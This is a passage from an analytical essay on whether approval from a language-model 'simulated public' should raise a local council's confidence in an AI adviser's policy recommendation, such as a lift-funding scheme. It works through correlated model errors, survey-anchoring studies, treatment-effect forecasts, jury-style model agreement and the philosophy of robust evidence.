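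Bang and colleagues call this anchoring, and compare it with averaging two models. Suppose two errors have the same mean squared size, G, and a correlation of ρ. If they come from two models answering one question, the average of the two predictions has a squared error of (1 + ρ)G/2. If they come from one model answering two questions, anchoring subtracts one error from the other, which leaves 2(1 − ρ)G. Worth is inversely proportional to squared error, so

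a second model multiplies worth by 2 / (1 + ρ),

a real answer to a related question multiplies worth by 1 / (2(1 − ρ)).

| ρ between the two errors | Second model | Real answer to a related question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2 | × 0.5 |
| 0.5 | × 1.33 | × 1 |
| 0.8 | × 1.11 | × 2.5 |
| 0.9 | × 1.05 | × 5 |

The two columns depend on different correlations, one between models and the other between questions. Anchoring on a question whose errors are only weakly related to those of the original question makes the estimate worse, because it adds the anchor's error without cancelling much of the original error.

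Bang and colleagues tested models on 246 questions from five weekly American polls. Claude Fable 5.2 alone was as informative as 31 respondents, and using twelve more models was equivalent to adding only 1.5 respondents. They also put real results from the same poll into Claude's prompt, rather than correcting its answers by hand. Including results for three other questions was equivalent to adding 7 respondents, and including results for half the poll was equivalent to adding 19.

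Some of this gain may come from learning one pollster's habits. On most of these questions, results from other pollsters in the same week raised the model's worth only from 30 to 31, while the same number of results from the same poll raised it to 54. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that questions from one poll share its sample and any errors in its methods. A model given half of a poll's results could therefore predict the other half better than it predicts public opinion.

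The largest gain came from using a national result to estimate the views of groups within the country, such as women or Democrats. Claude Fable 5.2 alone was as accurate as a survey of 27 group members, and the national result alone was as accurate as a survey of 15. With the national result in its prompt, the model matched a survey of 163. The models' errors for a group correlated with their errors for the whole population at 0.68 to 0.89, so correcting for the national error removed much of the group error. Bang and colleagues then settled their methods and repeated the tests on two later polls. The best model matched a survey of 33 people, eleven models combined matched a survey of 34, and the real answers again helped much more than the extra models.

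### Errors that cancel in comparisons

In *Wrong Together*, Saber Zerhoudi examines which shared errors cancel in comparisons between two simulated populations. Six models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, answered 60 opinion questions as if they were randomly chosen people from each of 12 countries. Zerhoudi divided each model's error into a part that all six shared and a part specific to that model, then checked how much of the shared part was the same in every country.

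| Part of the error | Share of error variance | Shows up as disagreement | Cancels between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by the models, same in every country | 38% | No | Yes |
| Shared by the models, varies by country | 21% | No | No |
| Specific to one model | 42% | Yes | No |

The shared parts make up 58% of the error variance, and 65% of this shared variance is constant across countries. (The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.) If the models overstate support for a law by 12 points in both France and Germany, they still get the difference between the two countries right. On average, the models' combined estimates missed a country's result by 19.9 points and the difference between two countries by 16.6 points. The improvement is modest because a comparison includes the remaining errors from both countries.

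A shared error shifts every simulator's estimate by the same amount, so disagreement between simulators cannot reveal it. This holds even for the part of the error that varies by country, and it also held for the panels of judges described earlier. Zerhoudi confirmed this by estimating the shared bias on each question as the average error in seven of the countries, then subtracting it from the predictions for the other five. The typical error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points, but disagreement between the models stayed exactly the same.

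Disagreement between the models still helped identify wrong estimates of differences between countries, where much of the shared error had cancelled. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as wrong if it missed by more than 10 points. For these differences, the models disagreed more on a wrong estimate than on an acceptable one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for estimates of a single country. But sending the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement to human respondents lowered the share of wrong estimates among the rest only from 64% to 55%. These figures exclude roughly half of the comparisons, because the data were too imprecise to show whether the estimate was wrong.

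Biases may not cancel in the same way when a council compares two policies, even if its simulated public is too favourable to both, because Zerhoudi found that the bias depended on the question. Corrections borrowed from unrelated questions typically raised the error to 24.6 points. The biases may be more likely to cancel between two drafts of the same lift scheme than between a lift scheme and a parking scheme.

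### Differences between groups

Simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (Smith 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Pew Research Center). Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured the exaggeration in four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones. The models made gaps between groups two to four times too large, and larger models were no better.

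The personas also predicted individuals no better than a simple table of how people with the same demographic traits usually answer. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the best such baseline.

A more detailed persona may not fix this, because models tend to use only one of its traits. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) compared eight models with real answers to 15 American surveys. Among real people, the views of a group such as Black Republicans were close to the sum of the typical effects of being Black and being a Republican. The models' errors were consistent with using one trait and mostly ignoring the other. This happened whether a model answered as one person at a time or estimated the share of a whole group giving each answer. For the council, a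 simulated pensioner on the ground floor might answer simply as a pensioner, even though the floor matters most to what that person would pay.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also found that personas with unrelated traits made very similar mistakes. They compared the pattern of errors for a persona with two traits to that for a randomly chosen, unrelated trait. The median similarity was 0.84, on a scale where 1 means the errors point in exactly the same direction. They attribute this to a bias about the whole population that affects every persona.

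Bang and colleagues' results are more encouraging about groups. Once their best model knew the national result, its estimates were as informative as a sample of 163 group members. They used newer models and asked directly for the share of people giving each answer, and the real national result corrected much of the general bias. The lesson for a council is to find out what the real population thinks before relying on a simulated breakdown by group.

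### Realistic answers do not guarantee accurate effects

Councils often want to know how people would react to an intervention, such as a leaflet explaining why upper floors should pay more. An intervention's treatment effect is the average difference it makes, which researchers estimate by comparing people who received the intervention with similar people who did not. A simulated public can closely match both groups' responses and still get the effect badly wrong.

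| Support for the scheme | Without leaflet | With leaflet | Effect of leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Simulator A | 63% | 66% | +3 |
| Simulator B | 80% | 90% | +10 |

Simulator A is much closer to the real levels of support, but simulator B gets the effect exactly right because its bias is the same in both groups.

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether language models that simulate realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either no intervention or one of eleven intended to influence their views and behaviour on climate change. Three language models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and effort on a task that led to tree planting.

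The language models' answers differed from real participants' answers by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about the same error as two regression models trained on the human data. But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on average, twice the error of the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effects was only 0.10, so a simulator's accuracy on answers in a country was a poor guide to its accuracy on effects there.

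Choosing a prompt for its realism could even make the estimated effects of an intervention less accurate. Li and Ji chose two promising prompts using only data from people who had received no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. Giving the models real answers from six similar participants made the simulated answers the most realistic, but increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Asking the models to reason from a person's values to their behaviour reduced the error in eight of nine combinations, but did not consistently make the answers more realistic.

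One reason is that the models linked attitudes and actions too closely. Belief in climate change and effort on the task had a correlation of 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulations. A simulated public could therefore overstate how many residents would pay for a lift, because simulated residents who approve of the scheme would be too likely to pay for it.

Earlier research seems to suggest the opposite. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, which matched or beat human forecasters. In the final version of the study, published in 2026, the correlation stayed high for experiments whose results were not public when GPT-4's training data ended.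 It was lower, but still similar to that of expert forecasters, in a separate set of large experiments that each compared many interventions.

Both results can hold because predictions can correlate highly with real effects while getting their sizes wrong. Suppose four interventions raise support by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a simulator predicts 3, 6, 9 and 12. The correlation is 1, but the predictions miss by 5 points on average, twice the average error from predicting no effect. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. Its predictions could help a council choose which of several leaflets to test, but not estimate how many residents the best one would persuade.

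The studies also differed in scope. Hewitt and colleagues' survey experiments covered many subjects in one country, while Li and Ji compared interventions on a single subject across 62 countries and found the largest errors in behaviour, which opinion surveys do not measure. Li and Ji also used small, older models, so newer ones might predict the effects better. Their main finding is that realistic answers are poor evidence that a simulator gets effects right, not that simulators always get them wrong. A council would therefore need to check its simulated public against the results of real experiments as well as real surveys. Even then, an experiment with a leaflet tests how people respond to a message, not whether the policy would get lifts built.

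## How much should a simulated public's approval count in an adviser's favour?

Suppose the council's adviser recommends the lift scheme and the simulated public approves of it. How much the approval should raise the council's confidence in the recommendation depends on how accurate the adviser is, how often the two models would be wrong together, and whether residents tend to approve of policies that benefit them. Researchers have measured the accuracy of forecasts for some kinds of policy, but the council would mostly have to guess the rest.

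### One model in both roles

The platform that Chen and colleagues built for local officials shows how the two roles can merge. It simulates residents and suggests revisions, and it can also have a language model draft the questionnaire from just a research goal and a sample size.

If the official also takes advice from the same model, the same training text shapes the recommendation, the questions about it and the residents' answers. Suppose that text gives the false impression that people on lower floors rarely mind paying towards a lift. The adviser may then recommend a scheme that charges them, and the simulated residents may accept it.

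The main outside information comes from the residents' profiles. Chen and colleagues based theirs on two-hour interviews about each person's life. Such a profile may help predict who would object to a scheme, but it contains little information about whether the scheme would get lifts built.

Even the predictions about residents are often wrong. Chen and colleagues tested 18 models on questions that real residents had answered. The best picked a resident's actual answer 49.7% of the time, and a small model trained for the task did so 51.6% of the time. Errors about individuals can partly cancel in a total, so these figures don't show how well the platform would estimate overall approval. Chen and colleagues say that a simulator should help officials ask real communities better questions, rather than answer for those communities.

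Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, searched for good combinations of policy measures against harms such as political manipulation with AI-generated media, using a model in place of the public to judge how well each combination would work. For each combination, a language model rewrites three short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. OpenAI's o3-mini then rates how severe and widespread the harm is in each version, as members of the public had done for earlier stories. The more the ratings fall, the better the combination scores.

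On 18 test stories, o3-mini's severity ratings correlated at 0.79 with people's. But a person or model rating a rewritten story sees only the effects that the rewriting model included. If that model wrongly portrays warning labels as stopping people from believing false news, it will describe a calmer election, and the rater will credit the labels.

Barnett and colleagues also tried two Claude models as raters. Both gave lower scores than o3-mini, but the drop from the old version to the new one did not differ significantly between raters. This agreement suggests the choice of rater matters little. It does not show that the policies would work, since all three rated the same imagined effects. Barnett and colleagues say their method measures perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and recommend it for choosing which policies to evaluate properly.

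### How good is the adviser on its own?

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested how well six language models could forecast the effects of interventions from the published plans of economic studies, without web access. The studies' results first appeared after the models' training data ended. Nearly all the studies were randomised experiments, on subjects such as help for job seekers, AI tutoring and property-tax appeals. The main sample contained 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

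To compare different outcomes, Vivalt expressed each effect in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome. If pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2 points. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 SD and an average error of 0.098 SD on the 862 questions whose results were recent enough to test it. The table compares the models with two simple benchmarks on those questions.

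| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's squared error was 39% lower than the better benchmark's, even though the benchmark used real results from other papers. The models' uncertainty estimates were also informative. Each model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models they did so 75% to 83% of the time. Errors were generally larger when the ranges were wider.

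These are good forecasts, but they don't give the probability that a policy recommendation is right. Vivalt scored forecasts of the size of an effect on one specified outcome, while a recommendation also requires weighing outcomes against each other, such as easier access for older residents against higher bills for everyone. The study plans were also unusually detailed, and studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast. Only about a tenth of the 14,103 questions Vivalt's models drew from the plans were in the main sample, mostly because the rest had no clear match among the published results.

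Vivalt does not report how strongly different models' errors correlate, and we can't infer this from their similar squared errors. Asking the same model again adds little evidence of accuracy. Astra's forecasts changed by only 0.011 SD on average in a second run, about a ninth of its average error.

Random error in the studies' results would also raise any measured correlation between models' errors. Where Vivalt could estimate this random error, it made up about 39% of Astra's squared error. Two similarly accurate models whose own mistakes were unrelated would therefore still have an error correlation of nearly 0.4.

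Adding simulated stakeholders does not necessarily improve an adviser's forecasts. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked three models which groups would gain or lose from each of 153 AI policies. The models did better when they considered all 34 kinds of stakeholder in one prompt than when a separate agent answered for each kind. On a scale from 0 to 1, separate agents scored 0.07 to 0.12 lower at telling benefit from harm. The scores changed by at most 0.02 when the agents read one another's answers and revised their own, and longer discussions brought no consistent gain. Le and colleagues took the correct answers from experts' published analyses, so the scores measure agreement with experts, not with the policies' actual effects.

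### When the same record misleads both models

The earlier jury model, in which every juror sees the same evidence, can also describe an adviser and a simulated public. Their shared evidence is what has been written about a type of policy, such as the studies, news reports and web pages in the models' training text.

Suppose that for a share m of policies, the record points to the wrong answer about whether the policy would benefit residents. Each model reads the record correctly 85% of the time, and the two models' misreadings are independent. Suppose also that half of all proposed policies are good and that the models err equally often on good and bad ones. The simulated public approves of a policy exactly when its reading of the record suggests a benefit.

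The formula for the jurors' accuracy then gives

accuracy = (1 − m) × 0.85 + m × 0.15.

If m is 0.15, each model is right 74.5% of the time. The chances that both are right and that both are wrong are

both right = (1 − m) × 0.85² + m × 0.15² = 61.75%,

both wrong = (1 − m) × 0.15² + m × 0.85² = 12.75%.

When the simulated public approves, the council's confidence in the recommendation should rise from 74.5% to 61.75/(61.75 + 12.75), or 82.9%. If the council assumed the errors were independent, it would raise its confidence to 89.5%.

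| Share of policies on which the record misleads, m | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, ρ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| How often the two models agree | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Confidence in the adviser alone | 85% | 74.5% | 64% |
| **Confidence after simulated approval** | **97%** | **82.9%** | **68.8%** |
| Confidence if errors were independent | 97% | 89.5% | 76% |
| Limit with any number of approving simulators | 100% | 85% | 70% |

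The first simulator's approval provides most of the possible gain in confidence. When m is 0.15, a second simulator's approval raises confidence only from 82.9% to 84.6%, and, as with the jury, further approvals can't raise it above 85%.

The council can't work out m from how often the models agree. They agree when both read the record correctly or both misread it, and the probability of that is 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, whatever m is. Yet the confidence that simulated approval would justify is 97% in one column of the table and 69% in another.

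These figures are too generous if one model plays both roles, because its misreadings will probably overlap as well. If m is 0.15 and the misreadings have a correlation of 0.5, the adviser and the simulated public agree on 87% of policies, but their agreement raises confidence only to 78%. If the simulated public always repeats the adviser's reading, confidence stays at 74.5%.

Simulated disapproval would be more informative. As with any two equally accurate predictors that disagree, it would lower confidence to 50%, whatever m is.

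### Approval is not the same as benefit

The calculation above treats approval as a judgement about whether a policy works, but real approval can have other causes. Residents might reject a useful scheme because they distrust the council, or welcome a scheme because it is cheap, even if it never gets a lift built.

In Barnett and colleagues' study, members of the public strongly supported government legal action against news organisations that spread fake news, rating their agreement at 5.8 out of 7 on average. But the researchers, who acted as an expert panel, classed the measure as unworkable. They cite government punishment of fake news as an example of a policy that would restrict free speech and the press.

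Suppose that most residents would approve of 60% of good policies and 40% of bad ones. Approval in a perfectly accurate survey would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, which would raise a council's confidence from 70% to 78%. A simulator that reports the majority's view correctly 80% of the time gives weaker evidence. The probabilities that it reports approval are

for a good policy: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56,

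for a bad policy: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

The likelihood ratio is 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, which raises confidence from 70% to only 75%. This assumes that the simulator's errors are independent of the adviser's. The result depends heavily on how closely approval follows benefit:

| Real approval of good / bad policies | Confidence after approval in an accurate survey | Confidence after simulated approval |
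|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 90% | 83% |
| 60% / 40% | 78% | 75% |
| 50% / 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% / 60% | 61% | 65% |

Each row starts from 70% confidence. In the last row, residents tend to prefer bad policies, perhaps because the benefits are obvious and the drawbacks come later, so approval should lower the council's confidence.

Shared errors can cancel even the modest gain in the second row. A record that makes a bad policy look good to the adviser may also make it look popular. Suppose that, among policies the adviser recommends, the simulator mistakes disapproval for approval 20% of the time when the policy is good but 40% of the time when it is bad. It then reports approval for 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 56%, of the bad policies, the same share as for the good ones, so the reported approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence that a policy is good.

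Revising a policy until the simulated public approves also weakens the evidence. Suppose each new draft gets an independent verdict at the original approval rates of 56% for a good policy and 44% for a bad one, and redrafting does not make a bad policy good. Within five drafts, a good policy wins approval 98% of the time and a bad one 94% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.04. Revisions may still improve a policy, for example by removing an unfair charge, but the final approval is hardly any evidence that they did.

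Simulated participants may also favour an action just because someone mentions it. Le and colleagues replayed 121 cases in which a simulated organisation had accepted a proposal from another, so the cases were not typical. Without the proposal, the organisations took the proposed action in 5.8% of cases. They took it in 35.5% after reading the full pitch, and in 40.5% when the prompt only listed the action as an option. The arguments for a proposal had no detectable effect beyond the mention of it, so a simulated resident's approval may be weak evidence of a scheme's merits.

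Approval still matters in its own right, because a policy may fail without it. Chen and colleagues note that one ground-floor resident can block a lift that everyone else in the building has agreed to fund. If each of 20 households independently has a 95% chance of accepting the cost, the chance that nobody objects is only 36%. Knowing who would object may therefore be more useful to the council than an average approval rating.

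### What has anyone measured?

The values of m, the 85% and the 60–40 split are assumed for illustration. The simulated public's 80% accuracy has some indirect support. The most accurate simulator in Bang and colleagues' tests typically missed by about 10 percentage points on older surveys. If real approval across schemes averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, a simulator with independent errors of that size would identify the majority view about 81% of the time. It would do worse on local questions if its errors were larger there, or if opinion were usually close to evenly split.

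No one seems to have published a measurement of how strongly errors in a model's policy advice correlate with errors in simulated reactions to the same policies. Measuring this would require the advice, the simulated reaction and the real outcome for each of many policies. Vivalt compared forecasts with real outcomes but did not simulate a public. Bang and colleagues did simulate publics, which they compared with real opinion, but they did not ask for advice.

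In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025), language models voted as residents in citywide referendums on transport policy. They mostly chose policies with similar priorities to those a mathematical model recommended, although they preferred lower taxes. Without real outcomes, we can't tell from this agreement how often both sources are wrong.

The closest thing to a direct test is Feroz and Kunst's *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), in which one model both designed an intervention and simulated the people it was meant to influence. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, replacing emotive words with milder ones. Feroz and Kunst showed 176 Republicans a mixture of original and rewritten headlines and asked how trustworthy and complete each seemed, and whether they would consider its point of view. They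 then had o3-mini answer as 176 simulated Republicans with matching traits.

The new wording had clear effects on the simulated readers but none on the real ones. Five other OpenAI models produced the same false result. The models may have reacted to a real difference that was too small to matter to people. When other conservatives compared both versions side by side, they rated the new ones slightly less biased (59 instead of 63 on a 100-point scale).

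In a second study, o3-mini changed how the headlines framed their subjects, and this did improve real conservatives' ratings. The simulated readers mostly responded in the right direction, although too strongly on some measures. All six models wrongly predicted that the change would work better on people who identified strongly with their political side.

The simulated readers therefore responded to both the rewriting that failed and the rewriting that worked. Two interventions are far too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, and all six models came from one company. But we would expect this pattern if simulated approval added little to a model's own recommendation.

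### Should governments use simulated publics?

A stronger case for simulation comes from a project in which officials could check parts of the simulation against reality. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) worked for 16 months with a university's emergency-preparedness team. The team rejected a first simulation, of how rumours spread online, because they couldn't check its results. Li and colleagues then simulated a stadium evacuation during the graduation ceremony, which the team could watch every year.

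An early version simulated 3,000 students and staff, and the team found it convincing enough to use in training before the 2025 ceremony. At the ceremony, the researchers saw that more than half of those present were family or friends, whom the simulation had left out, and that the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. Li and colleagues added these guests, bringing the total to about 13,000 simulated people, and judged that the new version matched an ordinary ceremony.

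They then used it to compare emergency plans. Opening an extra exit cut the time needed to evacuate 80% of the crowd by 23%, while moving the staff around made little difference. The team sent the exit proposal for a feasibility review and adopted two other proposals, which changed how staff guide people and set different procedures for different emergencies.

This simulation used information that a simulated public usually lacks. GPT-4.1 generated each person's intended destination and speech, but separate rules controlled how people moved through a model of the real stadium. The effect of opening an exit therefore depended on both the building's layout and what the language model had learned about crowds.

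The project shows that a simulation can change how officials work, but not that the changes make people safer. The team could compare the simulation only with an ordinary ceremony, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when afraid. They expect simulations to be most useful where officials can observe a recurring situation and have the power to change procedures, as in hospital staffing or transport disruptions. They are less hopeful about subjects such as long-term climate adaptation.

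Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, want firmer limits. They accept that simulations could help with evacuations, but point out that an attacker could use the same simulation to cause more harm. They also argue that ordinary tests of predictive accuracy don't work for policies that nobody has tried, because the outcomes can't be observed. They propose three conditions:

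- **Marginalised groups:** officials should not treat simulations of these groups as neutral technical findings. Historical data may reflect past discrimination, so developers should also check the results against what members of the groups report.
- **Participation:** the people whom a simulation represents should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds it, and should be able to challenge the results.
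- **Accountability:** the public record should name who made each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation.

Luo and colleagues also worry that a simulation could replace political debate. How to share the cost of a lift is partly a question of fairness, but a simulated approval rating can make it look like a technical question that the council has already answered. Debate can also change people's minds, so *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares simulated citizens with real ones at each stage of a 2017 South Korean public deliberation about two nuclear reactors, rather than comparing only their initial opinions.

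Both groups of researchers want simulations checked against reality, but they differ over how much a successful check justifies trusting a simulation in other cases. Li and colleagues found that officials who had seen a simulation match an ordinary event were willing to use it for emergencies. In the calculation above, matching familiar cases would show that a model reads the record well but leave m unknown for a policy that no city has tried. Luo and colleagues are therefore right to be cautious when a council wants to use simulated approval as evidence that a new policy will work.

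That objection has less force when officials use a simulation to find problems. The emergency team noticed missing details, such as wheelchair users' routes, only when an early simulation got them wrong. Similarly, a simulated ground-floor resident might complain that the new lift shaft would block the light from a kitchen window. The council can check this by asking the real residents or looking at the plans, so the complaint can be useful even if the council doesn't trust the simulation.

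## When does agreement deserve more weight?

Agreement between language models can be strong evidence that they are right. The clearest examples come from mathematics, where a problem has many possible wrong answers and different models rarely give the same one. Philosophers of science make a similar argument for results that several different methods support. How far these arguments apply to policy advice depends on how often the simulated public agrees with the adviser when the adviser is wrong. A council could measure this if it had enough policies with known outcomes.

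### A jury of language models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) used agreement to choose among competing answers. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote 12 solutions to each problem. Three models from other developers, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, then each solved the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions or one another's work. Liu picked the solution whose final answer matched those of the most models among the three.

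The table compares this method with four verifiers, which are models other researchers trained to score solutions, mostly in mathematics. MATH-500 and AIME contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Correct choices (%) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the 12 answers | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
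| Four trained verifiers | 92.8–95.6 | 33.3–56.7 | 33.3–36.7 | 26.8–32.3 |
| **Agreement with other models** | **96.6** | **56.7** | **40.0** | **35.9** |
| Best possible choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

Agreement did at least as well as the best verifier on every test, without any training on marked answers. Its leads over the best verifier were small enough to be due to chance, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. But agreement clearly beat having Qwen score its own 12 solutions, which never did better on these tests than taking Qwen's most common answer.

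Liu also had all four models answer directly, and reports that they all gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. The mathematics count is slightly too low, because Liu's accuracy figures imply two unanimous errors on MATH-500. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder mathematics problems, the models were unanimously wrong 4% of the time, compared with 3% on the science questions.

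Two of the six science errors were correct answers that the grading program had rejected because of their format. In another, all four models gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. In a fourth, all four made the same assumption about how a particle accelerator works and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

Six errors in 198 may sound few, but the models agreed unanimously on only 26 of the science questions, so nearly a quarter of their unanimous answers counted as wrong. Liu's figures also show how much unanimity adds for an observer who already knows the panel's most common answer:

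| | Most common answer right | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Likelihood ratio of unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 478 of 500 | 423 | 2 | 9.7 |
| GPQA | 73 of 198 | 20 | 6 | 5.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 495 of 674 | 333 | 27 | 4.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 458 of 1,000 | 337 | 143 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,283 of 1,319 | 1,215 | 18 | 1.9 |

The first two ratios are rough because they are based on very few errors, but unanimity was useful evidence on every test. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 and 77% on GPQA, mostly because the models were more accurate on MATH-500 overall. The panel made few mistakes on GSM8K, but half of them were unanimous.

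### Why wrong answers need to scatter

Liu explains these results with a simple model. When a language model errs, it picks the most tempting wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other model gives. The chance that all M models in a panel give the same wrong answer is then

P(all M are wrong) × sᴹ.

If four models are each 70% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 because questions vary in difficulty, all four are right on 45% of questions and all four are wrong on 9.3%. When s is 0.5, they give the same wrong answer on only one-sixteenth of that 9.3%, so a unanimous answer is right 98.7% of the time. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s is 1 and a unanimous answer is right 82.8% of the time. The models are equally accurate in both cases, but when s is 0.5, most of their joint failures show up as disagreement.

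Ding found a similar contrast when asking one model the same question 50 times. The more often GPT-4.1 mini gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. The rank correlation between frequency and correctness was 0.52 to 0.59 on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but only 0.26 to 0.38 on four-option science questions. The two tests differ in other ways, so the number of options may not explain the whole gap. Consistency was a worse guide to correctness for the larger GPT-4.1. When that model gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, the answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

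A second model can help detect mistakes that the first repeats. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is according to another model. On three tests of knowledge and mathematics, this measure flagged errors better than the first model's uncertainty.

If the adviser and the simulated public both misjudge which of two lift schemes is better, they must choose the same one, because there is only one wrong answer. Agreement could be more informative if the council asked an open question, where wrong answers can differ, such as which objection is most likely to stop the scheme. If two models separately named the same unusual objection, their agreement would be stronger evidence than two approvals, unless both had learned it from the same widely copied guide.

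### When different methods converge

Scientists often trust a result more when several methods lead to it. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls such results robust. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes a procedure in which researchers measure or derive something in a variety of independent ways, look for what stays the same, find out what that sameness depends on, and explain any failures. If three derivations each have an independent 10% chance of being faulty, the chance that all three are faulty is one in 1,000.

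In an essay reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012), Wimsatt warns that robustness is illusory when the methods share a flaw. His example is group selection, in which evolution favours traits because they help whole groups survive and multiply. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of group selection, and almost all of them predicted that it would rarely matter. But in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

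The twelve models agreed because they shared unrealistic assumptions. Wade identified five, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of them, and five models included all five. Under one assumption, groups could differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced. The modellers included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, so their differing opinions had not kept them from sharing these assumptions.

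Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, show that even truly independent sources do not always give stronger support. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or useless. A useless instrument gives a positive reading with probability a, whatever the truth. Two positive readings from one instrument support a hypothesis more than one positive reading from each of two independent instruments if

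(1 − a)(1 − r) > 1/2.

For example, let a and r both be 20%, and let the hypothesis start at even odds. The instruments test for a sign that is present 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% if it is false. Two positive readings from one instrument raise confidence in the hypothesis to 80%, while one positive reading from each of two instruments raises it only to 77%. A useless instrument would give two positive readings just 4% of the time, so the repetition suggests the instrument works.

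This result depends on useless instruments giving a fresh random reading each time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assumes instead that an unreliable source is biased and repeats its mistake. With the same numbers, the two assumptions give:

| An unreliable instrument | Two readings from one instrument | One reading from each of two |
|---|---|---|
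| Gives a random reading each time | 80% | 77% |
| Always gives the same reading | 65% | 77% |

In the second row, repeating the measurement adds nothing, because confidence was already 65% after one reading. Claveau and Grenier prove in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that if unreliable sources are biased in this way, two fully independent sources are always better evidence than one source consulted twice. But they find exceptions when sources are partly independent or test different consequences of a hypothesis, and conclude that preferring varied evidence is at best a rule of thumb. Language models seem closer to the second row. In Liu's tests, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model and 0.47 between models from different developers.

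Bovens and Hartmann's model also shows that a second favourable answer, to a different question, can lower confidence. This matters for a council that uses one model in both roles. Suppose that good policies show each of two signs of success 30% of the time and bad policies 2% of the time. A model has an even chance of being reliable, and if it is not, it reports any sign as present 90% of the time. From even odds, the first positive report raises confidence in the policy to 57%, but the second lowers it to 53%. Both signs together would be rare even for a good policy, so two positive reports mostly suggest that the model tends to report signs as present whether or not they are.

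### What has to differ?

*Robustness and Independent Evidence* argues that using different materials, assumptions or theories is not enough to make agreement between two sources count. Schupbach argues that statistical independence does not capture the relevant kind of diversity either, and favours an approach based on ruling out alternative explanations. For the council, this means asking how the adviser might be wrong, and whether the second source would give a different answer in that case.

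| How the adviser might be wrong | Would another model notice? | Would a survey of residents? | Would a pilot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It made a slip in its reasoning | Often | Seldom | Often |
| It learned a false claim that ground-floor owners don't mind paying | Seldom, if the claim is widespread | Yes | Yes |
| Owners support the scheme but never sign the contract | Perhaps | Seldom | Yes |

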